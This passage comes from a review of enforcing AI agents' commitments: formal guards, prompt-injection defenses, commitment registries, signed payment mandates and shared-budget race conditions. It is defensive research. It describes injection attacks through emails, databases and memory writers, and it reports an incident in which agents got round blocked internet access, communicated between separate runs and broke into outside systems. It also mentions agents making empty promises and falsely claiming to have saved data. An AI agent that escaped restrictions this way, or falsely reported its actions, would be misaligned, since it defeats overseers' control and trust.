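The total is $0 before the first order and $300 afterwards. The second order would bring the total to $600, so the guard blocks it. The software has to check the total and add to it in a single step, particularly if several instances share the budget. It should subtract a failed order's amount only after confirming that the order failed.

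The company also has to decide which period and which purchases the total covers. With a 24-hour total, the agent can order five chairs today and five tomorrow, and spend $15,000 in 30 days. *AESP* therefore combines a limit per payment with daily, weekly and monthly totals, and counts payments that are still in progress. But a total for all purchases would also stop the agent from buying a $300 printer and a $300 desk on the same day, even if the company only meant to limit single purchases.

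A separate total for each purchase request would allow the printer and the desk while still blocking the split chair order. This works only if staff create the request numbers, because an agent that could create them could file the chairs under two requests.

Other rules depend on the order of events. LeanGuard can check whether something was true just before, at any earlier time, or continuously since some event. For example, it can let an agent cancel a flight only after looking up the booking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a guard called FORGE that keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links between events that may depend on each other. FORGE's rules can therefore refer to earlier events that may have led to an action.

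### Rules for a single task

The $500 limit applies to every task, but many rules make sense only for particular tasks. An assistant should send money if the user asks it to refund a customer, but not if the user asks it to summarize the inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, had a model write a new policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious email can't influence the policy at this stage.

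If the user writes "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to look up the invoices before it pays. It then allows a payment only to Acme, and only for an amount on one of the invoices. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a map of the stages of a task and the calls that lead from one to the next. Sapien refuses any call that the map doesn't include at the current stage.

Some requests don't contain enough information for a full policy. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien first allows the agent only to fetch the list. It then has the model write rules for the tasks on the list. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore get Sapien to authorize new tasks.

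Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They didn't count how often attacks fooled the agent. They used AgentDojo, a set of 97 short office, travel and banking tasks, and Toolathlon, which has longer tasks with real software. For Toolathlon, they chose attacks that used the tools each task needed.

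| | Allowlist written for the task | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

*Share of attacks that the policy ruled out, from Tiffany and colleagues.*

An allowlist works well against attacks that need a tool the task doesn't, as many attacks in AgentDojo do. On Toolathlon it rules out only a third of attacks, because the rest use tools that the agent needs for its task. Sapien rules out twice as many by restricting the arguments and order of tool calls.

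This test comes much closer than the usual kind to measuring worst-case strength, since it doesn't rely on the model to resist. It falls short of a proof because the researchers used a model to search for permitted attacks and judged the unresolved cases by hand, so a better search might find more. The percentages also count every goal on the list equally, whereas a real attacker can choose one that the policy allows.

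### Rules about where data came from

Suppose an invoice arrives by email with a new bank account number. The amount and supplier may be correct, but the company would not want the agent to pay an account whose number appears only in that email. To enforce this, the guard needs a record of where the number came from.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where data comes from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model, which sees no untrusted data, reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. When the program needs information from an email, it calls a quarantined model, which can read the email but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the rules. One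 rule might refuse any payment whose account number came from an email.

A malicious invoice can make the quarantined model return the wrong account number, but it can't add a step to the program. The labels are meant to stop the wrong number from reaching the payment tool. An attacker can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

This protection makes agents less useful. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report in *NOMOS* that in CaMeL's original tests, the best-known configuration completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without CaMeL. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a later run with an adapted version of CaMeL, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. That version completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

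The loss has two causes. First, the privileged model must write its program before it sees any data, so it can't adjust when an email contains something unexpected. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* by running CaMeL without any rules on data. Five models lost an average of 21.6 percentage points on a set of multi-step professional tasks. The two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4. Second, the rules block some legitimate tasks, because these often use data from untrusted sources. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's rules halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

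### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so it may find a violation only after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it so that the model can fix the program. It can also require that an action eventually happens, such as closing an open security ticket. The check shows only that the program contains this step, and the tool that closes the ticket could still fail. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

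Garby and colleagues found a leak in the way CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the change happens. If the balance is high, nothing changes, so the variable stays unmarked even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. The researchers designed a language for agents and used Lean to prove that its labels prevent leaks of this kind. An agent written in this language resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its rules turned off.

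Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents that call other agents. They asked three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, and hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database was not affected. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and sent the email, even though every agent had followed its own rules. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data separately and keeping the labels on data as it moves between agents.

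### Attackers who adapt to the rule

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers while following a written company policy. Without the guard, five small and medium-sized Qwen models made at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, and with it they made none. The design should guarantee this, so the effect on ordinary work is more informative. Task success went from 72.7% to 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

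They also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read data in this test, so their success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes to data. On these, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and agents completed about 75% of ordinary tasks with or without LeanGuard.

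*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a simpler permission layer that searches the arguments of each call for 22 patterns typical of known attacks. It can block a call or hold it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It typically delayed a call by 8.3 milliseconds.

The researchers took the 48 attacks from known techniques rather than sampling at random, and Yuan and colleagues note that the system may miss new variants. Even with a random sample of 48, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. An attacker who has read the patterns can look for a harmful call that matches none of them.

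Attacks in a fixed benchmark mostly aim to fool the model, but someone who wants to defeat a guard will study its rule instead, as the split chair order illustrates. A less obvious case comes from NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues that let an agent pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. In 288 attacked runs on the banking tasks, no money went to the attacker's account, but in eight of them the agent paid someone else who was already in the transaction history, which the rule allowed. The benchmark's attacker always uses a new account, but a real attacker could first make a small legitimate sale to the user so that its account would pass the check.

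A low attack success rate may also be weak evidence that the guard works. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their benchmark without a guard. They warn against concluding that the model is immune, because adaptive attackers in a large test succeeded against every leading model included.

### The cost in legitimate work

Even a low rate of wrong refusals can affect many tasks. If AEGIS flagged 1.2% of harmless calls and these errors were independent, a task with 50 harmless calls would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, the errors cluster. All six false alarms came from database queries that used "or" to combine conditions, so an agent that needs such queries would have this problem repeatedly, while other agents would never have it.

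Sapien completed between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no rules. Refusals were rare, but 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Many refusals occurred because the policy-writing model guessed wrongly about data it had not seen. In one case, the user asked for the "London Luxury Hotel", but its name in the database was "London Luxury". Sapien also took 66 to 144 seconds per task on average, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without rules. Most of the extra time went into writing the policy.

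A rule can also block legitimate work when it functions as written. In another banking task, a user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. NOMOS refuses the payment because the user didn't name the account and has never paid it before. If an attacker had changed the number in the bill, the guard would receive the same kind of call. Progent, a system in which a model writes rules for each request, allowed payments to the attacker's account in this task.

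The effect is larger when most tasks depend on information the agent has to look up. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues changed one rule so that the user had to name the target of an action. Successful attacks fell from 15 out of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Guards can help the agent recover from a refusal. When LeanGuard explained its refusals, agents later completed 48 of the refused actions properly, compared with 34 when it gave no reason. The researchers also had Lean search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. For example, if an agent has spent $60 of a $100 budget and proposes to spend $70, Lean can suggest $40. Lean found a valid change for 88 of the 252 calls that the guard had refused because of their arguments, but the agents never received these suggestions.

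*AgentLTL* (2026) describes a softer kind of rule. The software holds back a forbidden call and warns the model, but carries it out if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. This may suit mistakes that are easy to undo. It would not make a spending limit binding, because an attacker who can get the model to place an order can probably get it to repeat it.

### Writing the rules

Someone also has to write the rules. LeanGuard needed 45 rules, in 583 lines of Lean, to cover 43 tools in three customer service settings. A model wrote the first draft from the written policy, and people reviewed and corrected it. The proofs show that the guard applies the rules as written, but they can't detect a rule that the model mistranslated and the reviewers missed.

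Yu and colleagues had a model turn two written policies into rules and found structural defects in 37% of its proposals for an airline and 13% for a retailer. In one case, the policy told the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else, and the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool.

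NOMOS finds such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. This comparison can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. For example, a telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught the mistake by replaying the rules on earlier conversations in which an agent without a guard had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

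Replaying successful conversations reveals rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too loose, because those let the conversations through. One attack in the travel tasks succeeded because a rule allowed more than the sentence it was based on. AWS lets customers draft rules in plain English and uses automated reasoning to look for ones that are too strict, too permissive or impossible to satisfy. This check can find a rule that allows everything, but it can't determine what the customer meant by an ambiguous sentence.

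*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the ideal, in which the written policy and the formal rules agree on every decision. Nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" also depend on context that the rules may not include.

### Ways around a correct rule

Several permitted actions can cause harm together. The running total deals with split orders, but a guard can't add up harms it can't count. For example, an agent might tell a supplier its budget in one email and its deadline in another, which together give away its bargaining position. A harmful message also may not need a tool. In LeanGuard's customer service and travel tests, attacks that worked through the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of cases with the guard and 41.0% without it.

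A correct rule can also give the wrong answer if its facts are wrong or missing. LeanGuard requires a customer's confirmation for some actions, and in the experiments a separate model stood in for the confirmation screen. It sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, and the guard then allowed the call. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look correct but break a company policy because of information the agent doesn't have. A guard that was given the relevant company data still made some errors, with 93.0% of its decisions correct.

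The guard also has to cover every route to the outside world. AEGIS checks only the calls that pass through its own software, and Yuan and colleagues say it doesn't defend against any others.

A recent incident shows how hard it can be to enforce fixed permissions. OpenAI had blocked its agents from connecting directly to the internet during internal training and tests, but the agents could use a shared service for downloading software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents got this service to make requests for them and also used it to communicate between runs that should have been separate. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The agents were trying to complete their test tasks, and no outside attacker was directing them.

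### Rules and judgment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the rules in this incident didn't cover the package service, and that security should never depend on the model's good behavior. Some people take such incidents as evidence that rules outside the model can't contain a capable agent. With explicit rules, people can trace a refusal to its cause and tighten a rule without allowing anything it already blocked. Retraining a model, by contrast, might improve one response and weaken another.

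The case for relying more on the model's judgment is that exact rules stop being useful where meaning matters. Of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning. In one example that the researchers wrote for Toolathlon, the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the agent to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent has to write the summary file in either case, and no simple rule can distinguish the two versions. A capable model might notice the change. And if models such as GPT-5.5 already resist most attacks, a guard that blocks a large share of legitimate work may not seem worthwhile.

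That trade looks different for a commitment that has to hold even in the worst case, because a model's good record can't guarantee that it will. The company can also combine fixed rules with a model's judgment, as long as the model can only add refusals. If a user asks Sapien to email Alice a summary of a document, fixed rules ensure the email goes only to Alice, and a second model checks whether the summary is faithful. An attacker who fools the second model can send Alice a false summary but can't send it to anyone else.

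The second model can also wrongly reject legitimate requests. In one Sapien test, it rejected a change to a rent payment because the user had called the payment a "standing order" and the bank's records listed it as a single payment. The purchasing company might accept some errors like this. It could let a model refuse a $480 order that looked like part of a larger purchase, while the fixed rule still refused a $700 order regardless of the model's output.

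## Registries that record what was promised

The $500 limit applies to every order, so the company can build it into the order tool before the agent starts work. The agent makes other promises while it works, such as Monday's promise to send a supplier a report by Friday. Software can enforce such a promise only if a record of it exists outside the conversation. A registry is a stored list of commitments, each with its parties, condition, promised action and status.

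### A secret word that nobody stored

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when nothing stores a model's choice. In hangman, the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. A chatbot playing host may announce that it has picked a word, but if it did, it picked the word in its hidden reasoning, which standard chat software discards after each turn. The next instance receives the conversation so far without the word.

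The researchers proved that a model in this position can't both keep the word secret and stick to it. Suppose the player has uncovered "_able", which could be "cable" or "table", and guesses "c". The right answer is yes for "cable" and no for "table". The model's probability of answering yes depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it can't be right for both words.

To test this, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The candidates were the revealed word and four others that fitted the guesses so far. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the rest.

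Four open models each played 50 games and passed between 2% and 12% of them. Adding one of four existing memory systems didn't help, with pass rates between 0% and 14%. Those systems retrieve what was in the conversation, which never included the word.

The researchers then gave the models a private working memory, a short text hidden from the player that the software adds to the context on every turn. Pass rates rose to between 76% and 100% when a fixed program made the model rewrite this memory each turn. When the choice to update the memory was left to the model, pass rates ranged from 12% to 78%. The fixed program worked less reliably when the model played a patient with a hidden illness, with pass rates between 18% and 96%.

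A private memory helps the host remember the word but doesn't bind the host to it. The model can replace "cable" with "table" at any turn, and the player can't tell.

### Fixing a choice with a hash

A hash function turns any text into a short string called a digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 is designed so that finding two texts with the same digest is infeasible. A host can therefore publish the digest of its word before the game and reveal the word afterwards.

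If the word is "hello", its SHA-256 digest begins with 2cf24dba. At the end of the game, the player calculates the digest of "hello" and compares it with the recorded digest. If the host had switched to another word, the digests would not match.

However, the player could cheat by calculating the digest of every word in a dictionary until one matched. The host prevents this by adding a long random string:

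1. Before the first guess, the software stores the word and a random string, and publishes the digest of the two together.
2. The model answers each guess using the stored word.
3. After the game, the software reveals the word and the random string. The player recalculates the digest and checks every earlier answer against the word.

The purchasing agent could use the same method to fix its maximum price before a negotiation. The random string matters even more here, because a price in whole cents up to $500 has only 50,000 possible values.

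With a hash commitment, the player can detect a changed choice, but only at the end and only if the host opens the commitment. The player must also insist on a single digest, since a host that published several could later open whichever one suited it. A digest also can't make anyone keep a promise. The agent could publish the digest of "I will send the report by Friday" and later prove that it had made the promise, but it might never send the supplier the report.

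### What an entry contains

Researchers in multi-agent systems, where independent programs interact, worked out how to record promises long before large language models existed. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) gives a commitment four parts: a debtor, a creditor to whom the debtor owes something, a discharge condition that defines what would satisfy the commitment, and a context group that supplies the norms and settles disputes. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) turns the idea into a data record with an identifier, time limits, a current state and a condition that must hold before the debtor owes anything.

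An entry for the Friday report might look like this, supposing that the agent needs the supplier's delivery figures to write it:

```
id:            17
debtor:        the company
creditor:      the supplier
condition:     supplier sends delivery figures
               by Wednesday 17:00
action:        email the delivery report
deadline:      Friday 17:00
release rule:  only the supplier's account
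               manager may release
state:         created
```

Naming the company as debtor avoids the question of which instance made the promise, because every instance works for the same debtor. But the agent then needs authority to make promises for the company. In Fornara and Colombetti's system, nobody can commit somebody else, so a request creates only a "precommitment", which the would-be debtor can accept or reject. The company could let the agent register routine promises, such as sending reports, and require an employee to accept anything else. Otherwise, a supplier could talk the agent into an absurd promise, and the registry would record it as the company's commitment.

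### The Friday report from start to finish

The entry changes state as events occur:

| State | Event |
|---|---|
| Created | On Monday, the agent registers the promise. The company owes nothing until the figures arrive. |
| Active | On Tuesday, the supplier sends the figures. |
| Discharged | On Thursday, the company emails the report. |
| Violated | Friday 17:00 passes without a report. |
| Cancelled | The company withdraws the promise. |
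| Released | The supplier tells the company that it no longer needs the report. |

*Possible states of entry 17. If the figures don't arrive by Wednesday, the entry expires.*

Software can work out most of these states from a log of events, and *Tosca* (2017) describes a language for doing this. In its example, a merchant's commitment begins with a price quote and takes effect if the customer pays within ten units of time. The merchant then has five units to ship the goods, and the commitment counts as violated if the log contains no shipment by then. For the Friday report, the software could use the mail server's log, so the agent couldn't discharge the entry just by claiming to have sent the report.

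Researchers disagree about the rules for cancelling a commitment. Singh lets the debtor cancel, subject to the group's policies, which can make a commitment irrevocable. Fornara and Colombetti let only the creditor cancel a commitment once the debtor has made it. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (2013), Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh let the debtor cancel at any time, but count cancellation as a violation once the condition has been met. Under that rule, the company could withdraw on Monday without fault, but withdrawing after the supplier had done its part would be a violation.

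Whether an agent is released from a promise depends on who says so. If a colleague reports that the creditor (the person the promise was made to) no longer needs something, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) treats the report only as a reason to ask the creditor.

### Reading a registry and acting on it

Much research on multi-agent systems treats commitments as norms that agents can break. In *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations*, Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio (2011) object to enforcing rules by making forbidden actions impossible. They argue that an agent should be able to break a rule and accept the penalty, and that rules written into the definitions of actions are hard to find and update.

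Freedom to break a rule makes sense for independent traders, but the purchasing company wants its agent's promises to hold even when an adversary controls the context. A registry that the agent only reads can't ensure this, so other software has to act on the entries. The rules can still be easy to find and update if that software reads them from the registry.

For the Friday report, a scheduler could find on Thursday morning that entry 17 was active and start an instance with the entry in its context. On Friday at 17:00, the scheduler would check the mail log and alert an employee if the report had not gone out.

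A guard can use the registry to enforce promises not to do something. Suppose the agent has promised to buy paper from only one supplier until June 30. The entry lists the product, the supplier and the end date, and the guard refuses any order for paper from another supplier until that date. The company doesn't have to write a new rule for each promise of this type, because the guard fills in the details from the entry.

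Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system in which language model agents delegate work through commitment records. The system prevents agents from starting work on requests they haven't accepted and from reopening discharged commitments. An agent that delegates a task must check evidence of the result before discharging the commitment, but a convincing false report could still deceive it. The system scored up to 18.7 percentage points higher on tasks than other ways of coordinating agents, though this figure reflects the whole method and not just the records.

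### Anchored and empty promises

A registry is useful only if promises get recorded in it. Tang and colleagues found that small open models often promise things they can't do. In their terms, a promise is anchored if, in the same turn, the agent calls a tool that can carry it out. The promise of a Friday report would be anchored if the agent created the scheduler entry before replying to the supplier. A promise is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out.

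They sent their 293 requests to agents with five sets of tools. The last three sets in the table each add one ability to the basic tools:

| Tools | Failed replies |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

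*Failure rates of four small open models, from Tang and colleagues.*

Each tool mostly prevented the kind of failure it addressed. Agents with a scheduler still promised to send emails, although they had no email tool. Agents with a memory tool claimed in 10.4% of their replies to have saved something when they had not called the tool. When models had no tools and were told they worked in customer support, 27.3% of their promises were about what a colleague or team would do, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant.

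The researchers tried three fixes: telling the model what its software could do, giving it a "capability card" with instructions to call the right tool or decline, and having a separate checker flag bad replies for the model to rewrite. They also measured over-refusal, in which an agent declines a request it could have fulfilled.

| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
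|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

*Changes in percentage points for the small open models, from Tang and colleagues.*

Checking and rewriting replies worked best, though with a memory tool it raised over-refusal by 5.0 points. It also changes only the reply, so if the agent promises a reminder without scheduling one, rewriting removes the promise but the user still has no reminder. None of the fixes made the models call the scheduler reliably.

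The failure rates depend heavily on where the requests came from. More than half came from templates, and with no tools, 51.7% of replies to these failed, compared with 26.2% for requests adapted from voice assistant commands and 12.0% for those from customer support. The checker also flagged some replies that people considered acceptable, but Tang and colleagues still put the main failure rate at 31.5% or more after allowing for every such disagreement.

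The purchasing company could have the registry software send its own confirmation, such as "Entry 17: report due Friday 17:00", rather than rely on the agent's wording. The supplier would then know to rely only on promises that came with a confirmation.

### When a model writes the record

The company could let a model maintain the registry by reading messages and updating the entries. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests a similar arrangement for permissions. Its benchmark, EAL-Bench, contains invented company histories in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, in which managers grant, narrow and withdraw permissions. One model, the writer, turns each history into a memory. Another, the executor, receives a request and decides what to do using only that memory. A fixed program calculates the right answer from a ledger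 that neither model can see.

In one case, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". This record has no authority to change the permission, but the writer adds refreshments to the memory. The executor then places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

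| How the writer made the memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Legitimate requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Free text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, updated step by step and rebuilt from the full history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

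*Averages across the three fields, from Cerruti and colleagues, with seven writers and two executors.*

When the writer updated the memory step by step, storing permissions in structured records led to nearly twice as many unauthorized actions as storing them in free text. The writer worked only from its previous memory and the latest messages, so errors carried over from one step to the next. It sometimes recorded an unofficial statement as a new permission. In other cases, the software rejected the writer's update for a real change, often leaving an old permission in place.

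The problem came from the memory, not the executors. Neither executor had made a mistake when given a correct memory. When the memory wrongly granted a permission, they acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, the executors took the unpermitted action in 1 of 390 trials.

Writers treated the agent's own activity log as a source of permission. When the researchers added the log to the history, the writers created 171 permission records that cited nothing else, compared with 4 when the researchers added neutral messages instead.

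The defenses had drawbacks. Deleting every record that cited someone without authority cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. In another design, the model only identified changes and a fixed program applied them. Unauthorized actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%, mostly because the model missed changes. Rebuilding the memory avoided this loss, but the benefit could disappear quickly. In one procurement test, unauthorized actions were at 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two more updates followed the rebuild.

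The histories were artificial and involved no attacker, so the rates don't show what would happen in the worst case. A supplier who knew about this weakness could put a false restatement of a permission in an invoice. The hidden ledger is a better pattern for the company's registry than the writers' memories, because only authorized events change it and a program does the calculation. Managers could create these events by filling in a form, so no model would have to interpret their messages.

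### Promises that don't fit

A registry can easily record "Email the report by Friday 17:00", but "I'll get back to you soon" has no deadline, and "we'll look after you on price" has no condition that a program can check. If the software omits such promises, the supplier may rely on something the company no longer tracks. Forcing them into the standard fields may change what they mean.

Singh distinguishes promising to make the sky green from promising to make it appear green to the creditor. The company likewise has to decide whether it promised a report or a report that satisfies the supplier. A program can check the mail log for a report, but only the supplier can say whether it is satisfied, and the supplier might refuse to say so to win a concession.

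A debtor can also keep a clear promise in a way the registry doesn't recognize. Meneguzzi and colleagues discuss customers who pay a $10 debt as $6 and then $4, or who pay for two orders at once. A registry programmed to look for a single $10 payment would record a violation. Programmers can add rules for such cases, but each addition makes the registry harder to check.

Finding promises automatically is also unreliable, so a registry filled this way would miss real promises and include fictional ones. Tang and colleagues' detector found a promise in only 69% of the replies in which people found one. In ordinary chat logs, people confirmed only 7 of the 49 empty promises it had flagged. Most of the others came from text the user had asked for, such as a story or an email, or from the model describing what it was about to do in the same reply.

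An attacker can exploit errors in a registry's entries. A supplier might get the agent to register a discount that nobody had agreed to, or word a promise ambiguously so that it could later choose the more favorable reading. Having both parties approve each new entry would catch some of these problems before anyone relied on it, but would slow down routine business.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

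Online payment companies are developing a similar kind of record for agents that shop. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google created, uses signed "mandates" that the agent carries with it. Suppose a user wants an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120:

1. The agent drafts the limits on the purchase.
2. The user reviews and signs them on a trusted screen, which a language model must not control.
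3. The agent chooses the shoes, and the merchant signs the details of the order.
4. The agent signs a mandate containing a digest of the order and presents it with the user's signed limits.
5. The merchant and the provider of the payment credentials check, using deterministic code, that the purchase fits the limits.

The agent can't raise the limit to $200 without invalidating the user's signature. Text can also be guessable, as in the hangman example, so the protocol requires merchants to use a signature method with a random element. This prevents an attacker from looking up the digest in a table prepared in advance.

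A valid signature doesn't show that the limits match what the user wanted, because the agent drafts them and the user may not read them carefully. The agent could also try to use the limits in one mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids this, but makes the shopping agent responsible for preventing it, even though it also treats that agent as a potential attacker. To enforce the rule, someone else would have to record which mandates the agent had already used.

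Mandates have not yet been confirmed as a registry in everyday use. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2 of the protocol (AP2), which added purchases made while the user is absent, as a pre-release. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, received AP2 from Google and a related system from Mastercard. The alliance still had to review and develop both, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

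*Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) notes that Visa announced live transactions by AI agents in July 2026, but the announcement doesn't establish that the agents carried signed mandates. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and payment networks did not routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which develops technical standards for card payments, was still working on a framework for sharing that information.

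## Commitments shared by many copies of one model

The purchasing company may run dozens of instances of its agent at once, one per staff request. Suppose it promises its finance department that the agents will spend at most $500 in total this week. Each instance can check its own order, but the promise covers the sum of all the orders. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents who each check only their own spending can't guarantee that they will stay within a shared budget. Two agents can start from the same balance and each make a purchase that fits the budget, but the two purchases together can exceed it. A more capable model has the same problem, because its context doesn't show what another instance is about to buy.

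### How two valid orders break one limit

Suppose a shared database holds the remaining balance, and two instances, A and B, each want to buy a $300 printer:

| Step | Event | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the balance. | $500 |
| 2 | B reads the balance. | $500 |
| 3 | A finds that $300 is within $500 and sends its order. | $500 |
| 4 | B finds the same and sends its order. | $500 |
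| 5 | A subtracts $300 from the $500 it read and stores the result. | $200 |
| 6 | B does the same. | $200 |

The company has spent $600, but the database shows $200 left. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order of the steps. If A had stored its result before B read the balance, B would have found only $200 and stopped.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the race with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units for calls to a model. Each call used 23 units. The software checked the balance before a call and recorded the usage afterwards, so all three agents passed the check before it had recorded any usage. They used 69 units in each of 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the flaw but don't show how common it is. Khan also found 11 cases of the same pattern in public reports about agent software. *A Formal Analysis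 of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) lists a similar flaw in the payment protocol x402, where simultaneous requests can rely on the same reading of an allowance.

The company could instead put the running total into every instance's context. Heng tested this with teams of three agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams ran between 57 and 72 commands in each of five trials. Showing teams the live count cut the median from 70 to 29, but they still broke the limit in four of five trials. When the software refused the 21st command, every team stopped at 20, and average progress on the task didn't fall. An earlier guard had made no difference because it counted entries in the task's records, not the commands the teams ran.

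### Checking and reserving in one step

The repair is the single-step update that a running total already needs, except that the software now sets the money aside before it sends the order:

```
in one indivisible step
    if spent + reserved + order.price > 500
        refuse the order
    otherwise
        add order.price to reserved

then send the order
```

If A goes first, the software reserves $300. B's order would bring the total to $600, so the software rejects it, and B can look for a printer that costs $200 or less. Once the supplier confirms A's order, the software moves the $300 from "reserved" to "spent". If the supplier confirms that it will not fill the order, the software releases the money.

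The sum of spent and reserved money starts at zero, and no operation can raise it above $500. The limit therefore holds for any number of instances and any sequence of events. As with a guard for a single agent, every order has to pass through the check. The reserved amount also has to include tax and delivery, so that the final charge does not exceed it.

In Khan's experiment, this repair ended the overspending but let only one of the three agents proceed. The software reserved 31 units for each call to be safe, so two reservations would have exceeded the limit of 60, although two calls would have cost only 46.

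*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a review of the field by Zhou and Zhang (2026), discusses an agent with permission to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items. If the first purchasing agent has to reserve the only permitted item before ordering, the second has nothing left to buy.

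A retry can cause the same problem. Services often recognize a repeated request by its identifier and ignore it, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an AI agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the order or use a different tool, and the service would then treat the new attempt as a separate purchase. A reservation still limits the damage, because the new attempt also has to reserve money from the shared total.

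### Orders with an unknown outcome

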